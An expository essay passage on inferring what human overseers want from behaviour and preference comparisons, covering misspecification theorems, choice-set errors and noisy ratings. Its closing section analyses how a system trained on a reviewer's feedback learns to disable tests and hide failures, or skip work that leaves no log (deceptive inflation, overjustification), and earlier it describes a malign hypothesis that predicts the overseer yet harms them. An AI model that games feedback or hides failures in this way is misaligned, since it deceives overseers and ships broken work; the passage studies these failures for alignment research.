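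An explanation can contain more information than the data and still be the shortest way to produce them. The law of gravity and a list of starting positions imply more than a table of where the planets were each night, but they are probably shorter than the table. If the brain stored a reward function and ran a planner on it, the true planner and reward function might be the shortest program for the person's behaviour. But they would be shorter than the degenerate and reversed pairs by only the few bits needed to build those pairs from them. Using a different programming language could erase this difference, and more behavioural data would not increase it.

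Armstrong has said in discussion that two bits of information are enough to rule out all three degenerate pairs. He expects nearly degenerate pairs to take their place, so a designer who excluded them all would in effect have specified the true pair by hand. He thinks the split between wants and mistakes feels simple to people because they can't help inferring what others think and want.

Examining a person's reasoning could help show what they want. The preprint describes Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning could tell which one she has if they knew which parts represented the cards and which represented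 Bob, but identifying those parts in a human brain is an unsolved problem.

### Actions, beliefs and plans that the learner cannot see

The theorems concern a learner with perfect data and no assumptions. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans look at the opposite case, a learner with ordinary data and a specific but wrong model of a person's behaviour. The person's wants are a hidden variable, since no observation shows them directly. If the model is wrong about other things the learner can't see, training for accuracy may push the inferred wants far from the truth.

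The learner must decide what the person could have done, since it may infer the wrong wants if it assumes they had too many options. It must also decide what counts as an action. If an airline pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, does the blow reveal anything about the pilot's values? Software that picks out actions in video would build in an answer, and the learner can't correct a wrong answer because it never sees the pilot's mental processes.

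People's beliefs are also hidden. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that takes 1 point of effort, and she leaves it until the last day. Many people behave like this because they discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. For example, they choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random slips was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the learner inferred that her choices had been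 very noisy, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work, and which assigns 99% probability to them doing it each day, loses about 1.4 bits over the first 99 days and 6.6 bits on the last, for a total of 8. A model that has the right goal but assigns only 90% probability to each day's action loses 15 bits. Selecting for accuracy would therefore choose the model with the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of language modelling, where models that ignored grammatical structure long predicted the next word better than models that included it.

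Predicting an overseer's actions more accurately would not always reveal what the overseer wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across many imagined situations, but most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. They mention that one could connect the two by treating the choices people make after long reflection as a guide to what they value. Predicting those choices is an ordinary learning problem, but the decision to trust them over Bob's daily choices doesn't come from the data.

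### Alien values and physical law

Kosoy disagreed with Taylor's view that designers would have to get value extraction right on the first attempt. Kosoy imagined people meeting an intelligent, cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied the aliens for generations, they would probably understand what the aliens valued, and they could then do the same with a second species and a third. Kosoy thought this would be much like discovering physical law, which the universal prior already formalizes, so someone should be able to formalize and automate the discovery of values too.

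In Kosoy's view, the alternative is that nobody can understand alien values even in principle and, by the same reasoning, that nobody can understand another person's values. Kosoy found this implausible and added that a rough approximation of human values would be enough for a good future.

Mindermann and Armstrong would answer that the human scientists rely on assumptions that aren't in their data. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and a formal procedure would have to include those assumptions. Physicists also have an advantage because they can hold the laws fixed, change the starting conditions and see what happens, whereas nobody can give an alien new wants while holding its way of thinking fixed.

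Kosoy proposed choosing the utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, much like a reward function) under which the person counts as most intelligent in pursuing it. Without further limits, this method picks the function that rewards whatever the person does, which gives the fully rational degenerate pair. Kosoy said several details were still open, including whether the method needed a prior over utility functions.

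Christiano objected that there may be nothing of this kind to recover. A person may consist of several processes with different preferences. These preferences may change over time, depend on which options are available, or conflict with the person's preferences about what to prefer. How such conflicts end may depend on the order in which the person thinks about them. He said that even his own behaviour wasn't well represented by any map from states of the world to how much he liked them.

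Kosoy replied that people call behaviour that fits no utility function a bias, which suggests that they regard its results as bad. Kosoy added that if nobody could infer values from behaviour, values would have to exist outside the physical universe. That doesn't follow, because a want may be physically present in the brain and never affect what the person does, for example because a habit of self-control always blocks it.

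Christiano then asked about a committee whose members want different things. Kosoy showed that if the members bargain until no one can gain without someone else losing, their joint choices fit a weighted average of their utility functions. Christiano answered that real committees don't reach such efficient compromises, and that the only way he could see to find the right compromise was to predict the committee's deliberation through to its end.

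Kosoy thought a good inference method would do this implicitly, by giving most weight to decisions made after much thought. A patient might take a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think but a conventional one after reflection, and the method would infer that the patient wants to get well. This is itself a behavioural model, in which mistakes come from too little thinking. It would not help with Bob if he went on smoking after years of thought. Kosoy conceded that fitting a person's wants and reasoning limits together could lead to overfitting, and had no airtight argument that it wouldn't.

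### Learning the biases from data

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. They hope a few minimal ones will let data settle the rest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how far this works when a neural network learns the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the designers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

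The tasks were mazes on a 14 by 14 grid, in which seven squares gave positive or negative reward. One of the simulated people planned perfectly. The others were two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, a planner who was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one who was not confident enough. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve. Each method received 8,000 policies from one simulated person. In the version where some rewards were known, 7,000 of these policies came with the true reward function, and the network inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000.

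The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward the resulting plans earned. They also measured how often each method predicted the person's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
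| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network that learns the planner, some wants known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Network that learns the planner, no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes a near-optimal person | 72% | 98% | 26% |

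Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But without either extra assumption, the network that best predicted the perfect planner's moves learned almost nothing about that planner's goals. The exact algorithm predicted those moves worst, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered the goals almost perfectly.

The exact algorithm also earned more than the network with known wants for all six people without noise, even the biased ones. It did badly on some of the noisy ones, earning 9% for the noisy version of the perfect planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but less than replacing an exact planner with a network hurts, and that for the foreseeable future designers need to combine learning with what they know about human biases. They used no real people, and they concede that people probably have different biases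 in different tasks, which would break the assumption all their methods share.

A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always walks away from a hole, whichever of two nearby rewards they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner can infer which reward they prefer, but only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

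Later methods still need assumptions, though different ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that a person chooses as well as possible given that paying attention is costly, and returns a set of reward functions and attention costs that fit the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error assumes people's behaviour stays fixed over time. It studies a person who is still learning, under an assumption weaker than noisy rationality. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey still lists this among the basic problems of both economics and machine learning.

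### Hypotheses that reinterpret the evidence

Kosoy later described a danger specific to inferring what the overseer wants, which is that a malign hypothesis can correctly predict everything the overseer will ever do and still be harmful. By contrast, a malign hypothesis about what the overseer will do has to make a wrong prediction to cause harm, so a query at the right moment can expose it.

Kosoy's example is the hypothesis that the overseer is really an alien inside a simulation who only pretends to be human and whose true values are nothing like human ones. It predicts the same approvals, complaints and answers to direct questions as the true hypothesis. Because the two never disagree about what the overseer will say, they never trigger a query, and a query would not separate them anyway. If designers supply the overseer's true wants for some tasks, as Shah and colleagues did, the alien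 hypothesis can match them on those tasks and assign alien wants in all the others. Its weight relative to the true hypothesis stays where the prior set it, and a system that acted on it could do great harm without ever making a wrong prediction about the overseer.

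## How much error in the model of the overseer can be tolerated

A designer can exclude the alien hypothesis, and the degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour, by fixing a behavioural model in advance. That model will be wrong somewhere, because nobody has a complete account of how a person's wants lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate behavioural model leads to a mostly accurate reward function. They think misspecification may be manageable if it does, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

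When a learner only predicts the overseer's verdicts, slightly wrong probabilities in its model cause only slightly more loss on each verdict. A learner that infers what the overseer wants has no verdict to check its conclusion against, so it has to be proved or measured separately that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the conclusion.

### Noise and bias

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose the learner assumes the function $f$, while the person really follows $g$ and has the reward function $R^*$. The learner observes the behaviour $g(R^*)$ and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function $R_h$ for which

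$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The assumed model is robust to the real one if every $R_h$ that solves this equation is close enough to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires $R_h$ and $R^*$ to have the same optimal policies, so a system maximizing $R_h$ would do what is best for the person. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Besides perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, the paper covers maximum causal entropy, a common model in which the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices.

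| What the learner assumes | Real behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None other than the assumed behaviour | None, even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Boltzmann rationality with a different $\beta$ |
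| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality tolerates a lot of noise if only the optimal policy matters. For example, a reviewer might want correct code and care equally about every patch, but approve 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the buggy ones. No single $\beta$ fits both rates, but the learner still correctly infers that the reviewer wants to approve correct patches and reject buggy ones.

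It gets the strengths wrong, though. With $\beta = 1$, it infers that a right decision is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points on a correct patch and $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$ on a buggy one. A system acting on these values would let two buggy patches through to avoid rejecting one correct patch, a choice the reviewer would disagree with.

Bias does more harm than noise. If tidiness misleads the same reviewer into approving 70% of the tidy buggy patches, the reviewer's most likely action is no longer the best one. The learner infers that the reviewer wants tidy buggy patches, and more data of the same kind increases its confidence in that inference.

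### A wrong rationality parameter

A learner that assumes a rationality parameter of $\beta = 0.1$ for a person whose real value is 1 infers rewards that are ten times too large. The ranking of policies stays the same, so a system that optimizes the inflated reward acts exactly as it would with the true one.

This holds in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the learner can consider the rescaled reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the second condition because its learner searches only rewards up to a certain size. With little data or a fixed scale, a wrong $\beta$ can lead to a poor estimate of the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal and Zurek, 2022) found that overestimating a person's rationality can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting $\beta$ to data from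 people improved the inference, even when their errors were systematic.

Suppose a learner is told that one of two options is better by exactly 1 point, but not which one. A person with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse option 27% of the time, so seeing one choice should shift the learner's odds by a factor of 2.7. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ shifts them by a factor of about 22,000. As a result, 27% of the time, a single choice leads it to assign over 99.99% probability to the wrong answer.

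### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a person turns down 10 points now for a reward worth 15 points in two steps, and a learner tries to infer the reward's value from that choice. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value, so the choice shows only that the later reward is worth more than $10/0.81 \approx 12.3$ points. A learner that assumes 0.8 divides by 0.64 instead and concludes that the reward is worth more than 15.6, which rules out the true value of 15. If someone offers the person 15.5 points at the same later date in exchange for the reward, a system that trusts the learner will turn the offer down on the person's behalf.

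The error grows with the delay. The table gives the smallest later reward that would explain turning down 10 points now.

| Delay | True discount factor 0.9 | Learner assumes 0.89 | Learner assumes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 12.3 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 steps | 28.7 | 32.1 | 93.1 |
| 20 steps | 82.3 | 102.8 | 867 |

In this example, a nearly right discount factor gives a nearly right answer when the delay is short. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in the discount factor can change which policies look optimal, but presumed that a small error would lead to similar policies.

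Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), contradicts that presumption. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. Worst-case regret is low if and only if this distance is small. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The result holds for all three standard behavioural models and in any environment where actions make a difference.

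The driver who chooses between the coast road and the motorway shows why. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 9 extra points for moving onto the coast road and the 10 taken away on the next step cancel out. At 0.89, the loss counts for only 8.9 points, so the coast road gains 0.1. If the two amounts are 9,000 and 10,000, it gains 100, and with the signs reversed it loses 100. A learner that assumes 0.9 treats the versions with and without these large amounts as the same preference, and the driver's behaviour gives it no reason to choose between them. However small the error in the discount factor, large enough amounts can produce the same gain or loss.

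The result concerns guarantees, and a real learner might never consider such an odd reward function. A learner that prefers small rewards would exclude the 9,000 and the 10,000. Skalse and Abate allow for this by defining robustness relative to a chosen set of reward functions. If the true reward function is probably in the set, and the learner picks from it, then robustness on that set is enough for a probably accurate result. In an extreme case from their 2022 paper, the person gets a reward for only one transition, so a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. The two-step example above was mild for a similar reason, since the learner could adjust only the size of one later reward.

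### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The 2024 paper has a matching theorem for errors about the environment. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the probability of any outcome of any action, the guaranteed distance is again no better than 0.5.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person on a slippery grid. Someone who tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for any move to the right, including diagonals, and subtracts 1 for any move to the left. Another subtracts 1 point for a straight step right but gives 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, trying to step right earns 1 point on average and trying to step up earns 0, so a person would behave the same way with either.

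On a grid where a step right always lands on the square to the right, the two reward functions are opposites. If a learner wrongly assumes the grid works this way and sees a person keep stepping right, it infers that the person likes moving right. That is the opposite of the truth if the person was trying to move diagonally.

According to Skalse and Abate, even a learner with the right behavioural model may infer a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour once the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change. This matters for a system that watches an overseer in one setting to serve them in another.

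### Small errors in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove a more general theorem in the 2024 paper, that no continuous behavioural model comes with any useful guarantee against errors that change the person's actions only a little. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward produces a small change in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.

At $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers the coast road by 0.02 points takes it 50.5% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.5% of the time. If the model of the person is off by that one percentage point, the learner can infer the reverse of what the person wants. A system that single-mindedly pursues the inferred preference will then always take the wrong road.

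This seems harmless, since someone who chooses almost at random has little at stake. But excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem. Adding the 9,000 and 10,000 points to a preference of 0.02 changes nothing the person does, yet it produces a large reward function in which only the tiny preference affects choices. A guarantee would need a lower limit on the part that affects choices, which amounts to assuming that the person cares noticeably about the difference between policies.

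### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the model of the person by the KL divergence, the average extra log-loss per action from predicting with the assumed model instead of the true one. They represent the reward as a list of numbers and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers.

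Their negative result covers any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the learner's error is more than half the largest possible. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer whether they want low or high numbers. The person wants low numbers but is strongly attracted to a tiny range of values right next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But if the learner's one observation falls in that range, it concludes that the person wants high numbers.

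The construction has to put the person's quirks exactly where the data happen to fall, and Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. They prove a positive result for cases where the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward numbers. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as the reward changes in one direction can't become more attractive again further on. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward numbers, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones and $c$ for the strength of the log-concavity, then on average over datasets

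$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\times\,(\text{average KL divergence}).$$

With $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, so the typical distance is at most about 0.2. Reducing the divergence to 0.0001 lowers that limit to 0.02. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a tighter bound on the error in the reward.

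The assumption can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues find a case in a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the environment can cause. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 points and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97, the bound is 500, far too large to be useful. The practical evidence comes from experiments.

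One set of experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The simulated person could head for a distant goal, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point, or fall into lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner assumed the person's behaviour was noisily optimal and inferred the value of the goal, which was 3, from a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others were short-sighted. For both biases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

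The other set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players had wrong beliefs about the thrusters or were still learning the game. Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights, then gave the learner models of the player that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the learner's error about where the pad was.

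Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance is a poor measure, since two reward functions can have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds.

Both sides are right about the cases they study. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had one unknown number to find. The discount theorem relies on a learner that can add thousands of points at one step and take them away at the next, which this learner couldn't do. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has a similarly mild result. Its learner infers a reward from people's comparisons while using an inexact model of the environment, and the inexactness adds a separate, explicit term to the error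 in the reward. A small error in the model of the overseer can do unlimited damage unless the form of the reward is mostly settled beforehand.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a learner that is wrong about which options a person chose from. For example, a shopper might buy an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

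Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both lists. They tested each kind 24 times on grids where a simulated person demonstrated a route. The reward depended on lava, the time taken and reaching a goal. Regret here is how much less reward the robot gets than one that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative.

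| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, the mistakes were close to harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the average regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the random process that produces the two lists is equally likely to produce them the other way round. Each harmful mistake is then balanced by an equally likely one, with the lists swapped, that helps by the same amount, though an individual robot may still make the harmful one.

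The harm is greatest when the person lacks the best option and also has options that the robot doesn't know about. The person's choice can then be the worst item on the robot's list. In one example, the person has two bad routes and takes the one that touches slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes through lava. The highest regret in this group was 24.7, in a setting where reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

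Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, but in the worst-case results in *I Know What You Meant*, a list that is too short is the safer mistake. The table suggests that they differ because adding options is harmful if the person didn't have access to the best one, and harmless otherwise. In the spilled-coffee example, the person can't manage the motion that the robot treats as available. For an overseer who judges code, the safer list probably depends on whether the overseer could have recognized the best patch.

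### People who act and people who teach

A person who knows a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is safer for the robot to assume that a person isn't teaching when they are, or to make the opposite mistake.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to get somewhere, is equally likely to use either, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person walk on the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, it now assigns a two-thirds probability to grass being forbidden. If it assumes a perfect teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is false if the person was literal and grass is allowed.

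Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The robot that assumes a literal person is by definition the best partner for one, so it does at least as well with a literal person as the robot that expects teaching does. A teacher by definition improves on literal behaviour when paired with the robot that assumes a literal person. So a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

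*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* tested whether a robot learns a person's objective better by assuming the person is simply pursuing it (a literal person) or trying to teach it. The data came from 60 people who moved around a grid with coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. In one condition, participants were paid only for their own moves. In the other, they were also paid for what a later learner earned after watching them. The robot that assumed a literal person did as well or better in both conditions. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

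One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach actually does. The model of a teacher described only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the gap. When they gave the robot that expected teaching a mixed model of people, the new model predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot inferred the rewards no better.

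One model can even predict behaviour better than another and infer wants worse. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observations, which I adapt here to code review. Reviewers who want tidy code write three comments, two "untidy" and one "needs work". Reviewers who want correct code write six, two "needs work" and four "buggy". Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B predicts that reviewers who want correct code write "needs work" two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

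Model A makes the nine comments four times as probable as model B does. With either model, the learner infers the right goal from "untidy" and "buggy". If the learner starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, "needs work" leaves it undecided under model A, while under model B it infers two-to-one odds that the reviewer wants correct code. Two of the three "needs work" comments did come from reviewers who wanted correct code, so the learner does better with model B, giving all nine true goals a combined probability of 14.8%, against 12.5% with model A. Model B's error cancels an error in the prior, since correct code was the more common goal. With the right prior, model A would do as well. A designer who improves only the behavioural model can therefore make the learner worse at inferring what the overseer wants.

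### Comparisons between answers

Developers of chatbots mostly ask people which of two answers is better. The standard model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is Boltzmann rationality with two options. If the answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the person prefers the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. Judging whole answers avoids the problems with discount factors and dynamics, but the model still doesn't describe people accurately.

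Some of the error is noise in people's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. In PRISM, a widely used collection of ratings, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. In another collection, PluriHarms, the typical rater did so on about a third. Noise of this kind would still leave the best answer ranked first, as long as raters prefer the better answer more often than the worse one.

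The shape of the noise can still matter. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested learning methods that assume the Bradley–Terry curve, using simulated preferences whose probability rose linearly with the difference in reward. Most methods performed much worse. A method that used only the direction of each preference, and not the strength implied by the curve, performed about as well as before.

Differences between people do more damage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that no number of comparisons between two answers can reveal a hidden mixture of types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that a learner that fits one reward function to such a mixture can favor the answer that is worse on average. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 2 points and 30% prefer answer B by 100. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, people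 in the larger group pick A 88% of the time, and those in the smaller group always pick B. A wins 62% of comparisons, so the learner rates it about half a point higher, but getting A instead of B leaves people nearly 29 points worse off on average. This loss has no upper limit, because the smaller group already always picks B, and a stronger preference for B would not change the learner's data.

People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as when a different quality decides each comparison. No reward function fits such preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups, where people's comparisons favour one group but the best-fitting reward function gives the other a higher average reward.

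Even a misfit too small to reverse anything can greatly increase the number of comparisons a learner needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that with randomly chosen pairs, any departure from the Bradley–Terry model raises the number needed for $n$ answers from about $n \log n$ to about $n^2$, ignoring other factors. For 500 answers, that is roughly 3,000 against 250,000. If the model is exactly right, the learner can use comparisons of A with B and B with C to infer how A compares with C, but otherwise that inference is no longer safe. The smaller number is enough only if the misfit in the probabilities is below about 0.000016, and the thesis estimates a misfit of 0.08 for a typical level of agreement between raters. It adds that this doesn't make the usual training methods useless.

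Some designers respond by making weaker assumptions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) pairs the usual reward-based model with a more flexible model of preferences. With enough data, its estimates are right if either the flexible model or the assumed source of the answers is right. Others change the behavioural model, which usually assumes that people comparing two stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that this assumption doesn't match people's judgments, and that earlier work predicted them better from how far each stretch fell short of the best possible behaviour.

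### What a model has to be near to

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition under which a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to infer a reward within a chosen distance of the true one. The person must behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would if their reward function were within that distance of the true one. A reviewer who is slightly mistaken about their own aims but otherwise Boltzmann-rational meets this condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses people of this kind and proves that, apart from error due to limited data, the learned reward carries over to new environments as well as the person's own mistaken goal would.

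The behavioural model doesn't have to be exactly right, but the preferences inferred with it have to be close to the person's actual preferences. Predicting behaviour closely is enough only under further assumptions, such as those of Hong and colleagues. Held-out data can measure how well a model predicts behaviour, but measuring the accuracy of the inferred preferences requires cases in which the designer already knows what the person wants, as Shah and colleagues supplied for some of their simulated mazes.

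Modelling the right kind of bias may matter more than getting its strength right. *Human irrationality* found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias but inexact details did significantly better than one that assumed noise. For inferring what an overseer wants, this favours a hypothesis class that covers many kinds of mistake over one that models a single kind precisely.

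The designer also has to restrict the class of reward functions, or at least give odd ones little weight, because if the class is rich enough, even a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate point out that this is difficult because the restricted class must still include the person's true reward function.

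## Overseers who are mistaken about what the AI did

An overseer with sound aims can still reward the wrong thing by misjudging what the system did. Suppose the code reviewer wants correct code but has no time to read the patches and checks only a log of test results. When a patch fails a test, the system can leave the failure in the log or disable the test so that the failure doesn't appear.

Suppose a working patch is worth 3 points to the reviewer, a patch that visibly fails is worth 0, and a patch with a hidden failure is worth −2, because other people will build on it. The reviewer thinks 10% of clean logs hide a failure, so they value any patch with a clean log at 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5 points. Half of the system's patches work.

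| What the system does with failures | True average value | Average value to the reviewer's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them in the log | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Hides them | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people know what they are comparing. A learner that uses it infers the right-hand column from the reviewer's choices, and a system trained on the result hides every failure. A more suspicious reviewer wouldn't fix this. Hiding failures works better than showing them until the reviewer thinks that more than 60% of clean logs are false. Above that threshold, the reviewer prefers a visible failure to a clean log, so the system does best by failing on purpose.

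### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of such cases. Their evaluator sees only some observations of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher average return (total reward) under that belief. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average return as the evaluator perceives it. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the average amount by which outcomes look better than they are, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the average amount by which they look worse. Then

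$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

They define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one. Deceptive inflation means the policy has a larger overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the evaluator. Overjustification means it has a smaller underestimation error than the best policy and is actually worse. "Deceptive" does not imply intent here. In the patch example, hiding failures raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2.25 and leaves the underestimation error at 0.25, so it is deceptive inflation.

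Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, training on such feedback yields the best policy or one with at least one of the two failures, ties aside. This is because a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse makes the left side of the equation larger, so its $E^+$ is larger or its $E^-$ is smaller.

Overjustification is the less obvious of the two. In one example, an assistant installs NumPy, a Python library, with default settings that log only errors, so a successful installation logs nothing. If the user suspects that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user is very trusting, it learns to skip the installation, since that also logs nothing. In all but four simulated cases, the assistant's behaviour switched at the level of trust that the theory predicted.

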